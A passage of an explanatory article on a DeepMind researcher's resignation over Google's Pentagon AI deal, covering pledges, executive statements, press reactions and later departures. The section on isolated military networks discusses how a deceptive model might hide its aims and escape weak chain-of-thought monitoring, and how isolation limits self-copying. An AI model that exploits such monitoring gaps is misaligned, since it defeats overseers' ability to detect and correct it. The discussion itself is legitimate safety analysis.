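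Turner replies that a person at the table would face the same pressure in a crisis as a governance board, but with worse incentives and no transparency. An executive owns shares in the company, has friends there and may base much of their self-image on it. Turner also points out that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Pichai had refused him a semi-independent board. The timing is a reason to suspect that Hassabis was making the best of a defeat, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

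Turner's main evidence is that the classified deal had no binding concession to employees who raised ethical concerns, even though, he writes, Hassabis had a say in every contract the essay covers. Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says the terms were close to the worst Turner had imagined. He asks when insiders would ever win a binding term if they could not win one in this deal.

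This is a serious challenge to Hassabis, but it proves less than Turner suggests. Nobody outside Google knows what Hassabis asked for, and Kurian's division handled sales to governments. The full contract is secret. Someone inside Google may have secured the weak sentence on weapons and surveillance, and someone with influence may have caused the withdrawal from the drone contest.

Hassabis may also have supported the deal. In a later comment under *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the writer, apparently Turner, says his impression is that Hassabis was "on-board while convincing himself it was the right thing". If that is true, Hassabis was not a determined opponent, so the deal does not show whether one involved in the negotiations could have won better terms. It would, however, show the main danger of relying on a trusted person, which is that they can change their mind and nobody else can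 hold them to the earlier promise.

Employees also could not be sure that Hassabis would keep whatever influence he had earned, or that his successor would use it in the same way. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis, and in August Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Google disputed that power was shifting from London to its headquarters and said his role had expanded.

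Written rules can also be undone, and Google deleted its weapons ban in February 2025. Turner's Framework would have let executives overrule its reviewers too. He argues that it would still have made overrides harder, because staff would learn about them. When someone instead argues for limits in a private meeting, they can lose without anyone outside the meeting finding out.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

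Another statement by Hassabis that Turner discusses, "nothing's changed about our principles", comes from an interview Perrigo published on April 27, 2025, exactly a year before Google signed the deal. Hassabis was answering a question about the 2014 condition and DeepMind's sales to militaries, less than three months after Google had revised its principles. The Pentagon did not order its officials to put "any lawful use" terms in all AI contracts until January 2026. Turner discusses the statement after describing the signing. He does not date it there, and his heading is in the present tense, so a reader could easily take it as a defense of the deal. His shorter article puts the events in the right order.

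Given its date, the statement is evidence of how Hassabis described the removal of the ban on weapons, but not of what he thought of the classified agreement.

Turner is still right that the statement was misleading. Hassabis said that the fundamental principle had "always been" to weigh the benefits and require them to substantially outweigh the risks. In 2018 Google applied that test to general harm but banned weapons outright. Hassabis did acknowledge in the same answer that "we've updated things recently", but he claimed that the update left the fundamental principle unchanged, which was untrue for weapons.

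Turner adds that weighing benefits against harms is not a principle, which he defines as something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. That definition is too narrow, since a company could violate a rule to weigh the two by approving a contract with obvious harms and trivial benefits. But his practical point is sound, because an employee could check whether Google had built a weapon but has little chance of checking whether executives weighed its benefits honestly.

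The revision might also have had a political motive. In an April 2025 interview that Turner quotes, Geoffrey Hinton speculated that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons. Hinton said he had no inside information.

### Unwatched models on isolated networks

Turner spent his career working on a different danger, that an advanced AI system might secretly pursue goals its developers never intended. In an appendix to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he argues that the Pentagon deal makes this danger worse.

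Developers of advanced AI are expected to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that a system will not cause catastrophic harm. Turner thinks any credible safety case from DeepMind would rely heavily on monitoring the model's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. A model that meant to deceive its users would have reason to hide this in its answers but might reveal it in its reasoning. He concedes that the written reasoning is not perfectly accurate.

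Turner expects that nobody with the right training would be reading the model's output on an isolated military network. He worries that a deceptive model would face weak oversight there while having access to powerful decision-makers and infrastructure. He is not asking for Google's engineers to read military secrets.

The argument depends on a guess about how the Pentagon runs Gemini, since neither Google nor the Pentagon has publicly described the monitoring. Running a model on a network with no outside connection also has a benefit, because the model would find it harder to copy itself elsewhere or contact anyone outside. That protection is weaker if the model can influence commanders or control equipment inside the network.

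The problem also extends beyond Google's terms. Anthropic told a court that it could not see its models after the Pentagon had deployed them, and a contract that banned autonomous weapons would not by itself ensure that a trained person read the model's reasoning. Better monitoring would solve more of this problem than a resignation or a stricter red line. Turner would like the military to work on this with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

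### Political capital and the duty to speak

Turner criticizes people who stayed silent as well as those who stayed at Google, and answers several objections. One is that they were saving their political capital for a more important moment. He accepts that this could explain why someone would avoid a public statement that used up that capital, but not why they would refuse private help that used none. His example of such help is the introduction to Google's decision-makers that he requested from Russell's association.

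Helping privately is less risky than making a public statement, but it still uses up goodwill. Executives may be less willing to listen next time to an academic who has introduced them to an employee campaigner. The objection that acting uses up influence is also more plausible for executives than Turner allows. Hassabis had many other safety decisions to influence at Google, and a fight with Pichai over the Pentagon could have weakened him in all of them. Turner answers that leaders who will not use their influence in the clearest case teach everyone that they will never use it. He thinks each broken pledge makes the next one less credible.

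Turner also agrees that nobody has to speak out on every issue and that nobody owed him their help. He makes an exception for people who promised to act and for people who built much of their public identity on opposing the practice at issue. The exception for promises is easy to defend and covers everyone who signed the pledge, but the one for public identity is weaker. Russell's silence was surprising because he had given hundreds of talks against autonomous weapons, but giving those talks did not commit him to joining every campaign.

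Turner says he concentrates on people with stated commitments. As a result, Dean receives much of the criticism, even though Hegseth made the threats, Pichai was responsible for the deal, and Dean had done more in public than any other Google executive. Executives could conclude that it is safer never to sign a pledge. But if nobody criticized signers for breaking their promises, executives could get good publicity from a pledge without keeping it.

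### Quiet non-compliance

A commenter under the essay suggested that Google could agree to the Pentagon's terms and then avoid carrying them out through delays that looked like incompetence. The commenter compared this to Bulgaria's dealings with Nazi Germany, in which officials promised cooperation and then let administrative problems get in the way.

In the comment that appears to be Turner's, he agrees that "strategically incompetent compliance" is often smart. But he sees no sign of it at Google, which had agreed that it could not veto uses and had promised to adjust its safety filters. He goes through Google's leaders by name and finds nobody likely to push for it.

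Outsiders also cannot distinguish secret resistance from ordinary cooperation, so any executive could claim afterward to have resisted. Secret resistance could endanger soldiers who were relying on the system, and if the Pentagon discovered it, officials would have real evidence for their claim that AI suppliers might sabotage military operations. Anthropic refused openly, which allowed the Pentagon to plan for another supplier.

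### Working with democratic governments

Google's leaders defended the company's military work as a duty to democracies. Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. The day after the signing, Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff that it was important to support national security "in a thoughtful and responsible way", according to the Financial Times article *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*.

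Turner replies that even if democracies would lose to authoritarian rivals without military AI, Google could supply AI for acceptable uses and refuse the others. He calls the choice between helping democracies and refusing the Pentagon's terms a false dichotomy.

Hassabis's examples support Turner here. In 2025 he spoke of defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks. TechSpot reported that at a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, he again named cybersecurity and biosecurity as areas where it made sense to support democratically elected governments. A contract limited to those areas would have fulfilled the duty he described, but Google agreed to allow its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose.

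But Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his limits, so Google might have supplied nothing for classified work. The harm to national defense would probably have been small, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply their models. Anyone who believes that Google's help was vital to democracies, or that its refusal would have prevented harm, has to explain why other suppliers could not replace Google.

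Turner does not answer another of Hassabis's arguments. Hassabis told Perrigo that he thought of much of the technology as a commodity, because capable models were now so widely available, including free ones that anyone could download. If so, Google's standard models add little to what an army could already get. But Hegseth wanted the Pentagon to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release, which would make little sense if an older free one were just as good. And the signers of the 2018 pledge made a promise about their own conduct, and they could break that promise even if others would have supplied the same thing.

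Turner adds that even a company forced to sign could have lobbied Congress for legal safeguards. Two days after the signing, Axios reported that outside groups hoped Congress would add limits on military AI to the annual defense policy bill. Google could have supported such limits while still supplying the Pentagon, and the limits would have applied to its competitors too.

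## Responses to the account and later departures from Google

Turner had refused to speak to reporters during the campaign, but on July 15, 2026, five weeks after leaving, he published his account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, on his website and on LessWrong. He also released the generic version of the Framework. His shorter article appeared in Transformer, a publication about AI. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark from June that only "public pressure" would rein in the big AI companies.

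### Press coverage and readers' reactions

Business Insider's *A DeepMind researcher resigned over its AI military deal* treated the resignation as part of a wider backlash inside Google. Two days after publication, Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, retold the campaign mostly in Turner's own words. Such coverage spread his claims without testing them, and broadened some. For example, Kanchwala reports Turner as saying that Google's leaders repeatedly assured employees the company would not sign. Turner claimed only that the senior managers he spoke to told him this.

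The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents logged the resignation under the title *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Its AI-generated summary describes the contract as having no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. The summary doesn't mention that the reported text contains a sentence against both, which lawyers consider too weak to bind the Pentagon. Turner explains the sentence and its weakness in his essay, but he also uses the phrase "without restrictions".

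Turner was less careful in his X thread, which he also sent to subscribers of his newsletter, turntrout. He told pledge signers still at Google to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit, and then wrote: "Here's a path Demis has chosen: deny anything has changed." A reader would think Hassabis was responding to the Pentagon deal, but he had made the remark a year before it.

No public reply to Turner's account from Google, Hassabis or Dean is known. Their silence does not confirm the account, because disputing it would have required Dean to discuss a private lunch and Hassabis to discuss his instructions to his staff.

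Most of the early commenters on LessWrong praised Turner, though several doubted that he could have succeeded. One, who had worked at Google from 2013 to 2017, called the outcome "structurally very predictable". Another thought Turner's expectations might have been naive and pointed out that managers often discourage an employee by answering once and then going quiet. That would fit Turner's account of what happened after he wrote to Hassabis, though a busy policy team could also explain it.

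A third commenter argued that the executives had no real choice because the administration would have obtained the best models anyway. Anthropic's refusal is evidence against this. The company lost government business and spent months in court, but it kept its two exceptions and continued selling Claude to other customers. Google's executives could also have refused, although doing so might have been expensive.

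A forum moderator hesitated to put the essay on the front page because it seemed partly intended to get Google "socially punished". The moderator promoted it anyway, expecting it to stay relevant for years. A commenter objected to the hesitation, arguing that Turner could not have explained his thinking without expressing strong opinions about Google.

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on Hassabis's public statements and Turner's resignation, called the story "a cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that this would not happen. It also discusses Hassabis's proposal for a standards body within the US government to oversee companies that build the most advanced models. He compared it to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

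Hassabis had earlier doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. He could support this proposal without contradicting himself, because an outside regulator would hold all the competitors to the same rules, which a company's own board cannot do. But a regulator inside the US government would be poorly placed to impose limits that the Pentagon had rejected.

### Which of Turner's claims have other support

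Turner quotes private words only with permission and describes private conversations as briefly as he can. He says this made him cut material that would have supported his arguments, but readers cannot count material they have not seen as evidence.

The rule protects Turner's former colleagues, but it also makes the account one-sided, because he prints his own messages and only summarizes the replies. Readers can judge how reasonable his note to Hassabis was, but not whether Hassabis answered with interest or just politely referred him to someone else. Turner does quote a few words from Mark Nitzberg, the director of the association that met in Paris, so either Nitzberg agreed to that or Turner made an exception.

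The table separates what other people have reported or what Turner has documented from what depends on his word.

| Claim | Support beyond Turner's word | What still depends on him |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent reporting** | | |
| Google accepted "any lawful government purpose" without binding limits | Several outlets reported the terms, and outside lawyers read the key sentence the same way | Nothing, though the full contract is secret |
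| DeepMind staff petitioned Dean | The New York Times reported the letter and more than 100 signatures | The higher count of about 250 |
| Dean signed the brief supporting Anthropic | The court file and press reports | That Turner recruited him and accounted for 8 of the 18 DeepMind signatures |
| Google never announced the deal internally | An anonymous DeepMind researcher made the same complaint to Fortune | Little, though a senior executive defended the company's national security work to staff the next day |
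| **Documents or recordings he published** | | |
| The Paris organizers told members they would be consulted | Excerpts from Turner's recording | The voting plan Nitzberg texted him and the later explanations |
| He urged Google's leaders to leave the immigration supply chain | The text of his email | That none of the three recipients replied |
| He offered Google a detailed alternative | The generic Framework and his message to Hassabis | The experts' praise and the exact version he sent |
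| **His word or his inference** | | |
| Senior managers assured him Google would not sign | None | The assurances, and who gave them |
| Hassabis's policy staff never evaluated the Framework | None | Hassabis's instruction and the staff's silence |
| Several senior employees would have backed Dean | None | Their number and what they promised |
| Dean never threatened to leave | None | Turner infers this from the contract's terms |

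The claims most damaging to particular people have the least support. Anyone can check that Google removed its weapons ban and signed the agreement, but the charges that Hassabis's staff ignored a serious proposal and that Dean held back depend on private exchanges that only a few people witnessed.

Turner includes details that weaken his case, which is a reason to take the rest of his account seriously. He acknowledges that Russell promised a poll only if there was time, that Nitzberg refunded his membership fee, and that Google's ethics review sometimes works. He also updated the essay when Dean left the company.

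### Dean and Hassabis leave their posts

On August 5, three weeks after the essay appeared, Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years and that Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive. Dean and three colleagues were starting an AI company that Google would invest in, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Dean gave no sign of leaving in protest. According to a press report that Turner excerpts, the four wanted "the fun–and the freedom–of doing a startup". In a farewell message quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, Dean told colleagues it had been "an absolute pleasure" to work with them. Google's planned investment also suggests they parted on good terms.

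Turner added a note to his essay the same day, writing in its heading that Dean left "honoring his pledge". He concedes that no public information ties the departure to the Pentagon deal, but he thinks it was good that Dean honored his 2018 pledge by leaving.

By leaving Google, Dean stopped doing what Turner considered a breach of the pledge. But saying that he "honored" the pledge suggests that it influenced his decision to leave, and there is no evidence that it did. By Turner's own argument, Dean had already been breaking the pledge for more than three months, because he continued helping to lead Gemini after Google signed.

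In the later LessWrong comment that appears to be his, Turner gives his impression that Dean was against the deal "but not particularly firmly". That would explain why Dean signed a court brief but, as far as anyone knows, never threatened to resign. Turner does not say what he bases this impression on.

Dean's departure supports Turner's assumption that losing him would hurt Google. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* called the changes the biggest overhaul of AI executives since OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, and quoted a former Google engineer's reaction that "it's so over" for the company. But Dean left on friendly terms, and Google had a stake in what he did next. If he had resigned in April over autonomous weapons, he would have damaged Google's reputation more, so a threat to resign then might have influenced Google more than the August departure suggests.

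Hassabis stayed, becoming chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and said the change would give him more time for "the big picture". Turner's demand that pledge signers explain why they stay therefore still applied to him. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's move and Dean's were unconnected, although the company had announced them on the same day.

Axios mentioned the resignations over the Pentagon deal as one of several pressures on Google. Its next major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and several leading researchers had gone to competitors, including another of Gemini's leaders. Axios did not report that the deal had caused either leader's move.

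Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab with the title of senior vice president. Some employees saw the lower title as a further loss of influence for DeepMind, as Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) also reported. For anyone hoping to revive Turner's campaign, the change meant that neither of the DeepMind executives he had approached still held the relevant job. In the same LessWrong comment, the writer doubted that Kavukcuoglu would resist the agreement from within.

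### The union request

Some of Turner's colleagues had chosen to act collectively well before he published his account. In early May two British unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union, wrote to Google asking it to recognize them as representatives of DeepMind's UK employees. Fortune (2026) reported that recognition would have covered around 1,000 staff tied to the London office.

Fortune reported in a headline that workers had voted to unionize over military AI contracts. A DeepMind spokesperson told the magazine that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that point, that the request was in its very early stages, and that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognized union. Both statements could be true if only existing union members had voted.

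The organizers were relying on the number of their supporters, which Turner had dismissed as a way to move Google's management. A union has an advantage over a petition because an employer that recognizes a union has to keep negotiating with it. But when a British union obtains recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions would have needed Google's agreement to bargain over which customers it served.

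### René Mayrhofer's resignation

René Mayrhofer, Google's director of security for the Android platform, announced his resignation in June. In July Turner wrote that Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

In a farewell note quoted in Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026), Mayrhofer said his departure had become "unavoidable" after Google signed. He also complained that management had "quietly abandoned" its goal of carbon neutrality because of the energy its AI models used. Like Turner, he thought Google had gone back on its commitments. According to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, he believed the company's earlier commitments had helped it attract engineers who wanted to work in the public interest.

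Mayrhofer objected to the Pentagon deal on much broader grounds than Turner did. He is a pacifist who had long ago decided not to work for "militaries engaging in offensive warfare", though he regarded strictly defensive action as somewhat different. Turner would have let Google help an army select targets for an offensive as long as a person properly judged each attack. Mayrhofer would therefore still have had a reason to leave even if the Pentagon had accepted the whole Framework.

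Mayrhofer also worked on phone security, not on Gemini. Turner's argument about supporting weapons applies to people who build the AI, so it would not have required him to resign. Mayrhofer objected to working for a company that supplied such a military at all, whatever his own job was.

### The October resignations

Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind research scientist who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement, first tried staying and criticizing it openly. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quoted him the day after the signing as "speechless" that Google would allow its models to be used for classified tasks. He later wrote an essay, "Trust is not Governance", which Turner cites as independently reaching the same conclusion Turner had reached about Hassabis, that personal influence inside Google had not produced real limits.

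Kirsch resigned in early October, the BBC reported. He had been a public critic inside the company for more than five months. He told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were neither meaningful nor sufficient for the safe and responsible use of AI in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Of the people who left, his views were the closest to Turner's. Both objected mainly to the lack of any dependable check on how the military used the models, and neither argued that Google should refuse all military work.

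Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left DeepMind on October 20. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI that would route power through electrical grids more efficiently. Her doubts began when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies cloud and AI tools to Israel, including its military (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The Pentagon agreement deepened them. The day after it became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and she resigned almost six months later without returning.

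Liguori told Biddle that she could not work for a company that would help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". In her letter to colleagues, she went much further than Turner, writing that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would be good for society on balance. She urged them to "stay human" and called the race to deploy AI agents in present conditions "a terrible idea".

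A better contract with the Pentagon would not have resolved Liguori's objections. Turner wanted Google to keep improving Gemini and selling it under stricter conditions, while Liguori opposed the race to build general-purpose AI like Gemini. The version of the Framework that Turner showed to senior employees also left out Israel, so it would not have affected the contract that first troubled her.

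Biddle contrasts her with the AI researchers who were resigning that fall because they feared AI might turn against humanity. Turner has something in common with both. He left over a contract that Google had already signed, but he also argued that unmonitored models on military networks would make an AI takeover easier.

Turner, Mayrhofer, Kirsch and Liguori are the named employees known to have linked their resignations to the agreement. There were probably others, since the BBC reported in October that more staff had left or were preparing to leave, though it gave no total. Four is very few compared with the more than 600 people who signed the April letter to Pichai, but it excludes anyone who left quietly. Turner's theory implies that departures on this scale would not worry Google much.

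### Google's position in October

When the BBC asked about the October resignations, Google said that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns, according to EconoTimes.

That does not answer Turner's complaint about the channels, which is that nobody with authority had to consider what he raised or give him a decision. He says he used the channels for months, including discussion forums, memos to the legal department and a message to DeepMind's chief executive. The Framework would have set deadlines for its reviewers and required executives to answer their findings in writing.

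The principles Google mentioned were still the revised ones, which EconoTimes described in late October as calling for human oversight, testing and safeguards. A review against these principles could lead Google to turn down a contract, as its earlier ethics review may have done with the drone swarm contest. But the reviewers no longer have a written ban on weapons to apply.

EconoTimes also repeated the BBC's report that the Pentagon agreement "imposes limits" on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons by requiring appropriate human oversight, a description more favorable to Google than Turner's. The sentence leaked in April says only that the AI "should not be used" for these purposes without such oversight. "Imposes limits" is too strong unless another part of the contract makes this binding.

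The same article also supports Turner's suspicion that the Pentagon runs Gemini on machines with no connection back to Google. On May 28, 2025, eleven months before the deal, Google Cloud said that the government had authorized its air-gapped appliance for work at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for information classified up to secret. Google added that customers could use Gemini at that level and at top secret.

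Google was therefore already offering Gemini for classified work, and it had authorized hardware that could run without an outside connection. This makes Turner's guess more plausible, though it does not show which product the Pentagon uses under the April agreement. If the Pentagon uses isolated machines, Google can check the agreed terms through the contract review it described to the BBC, but it cannot directly see how the military uses Gemini.
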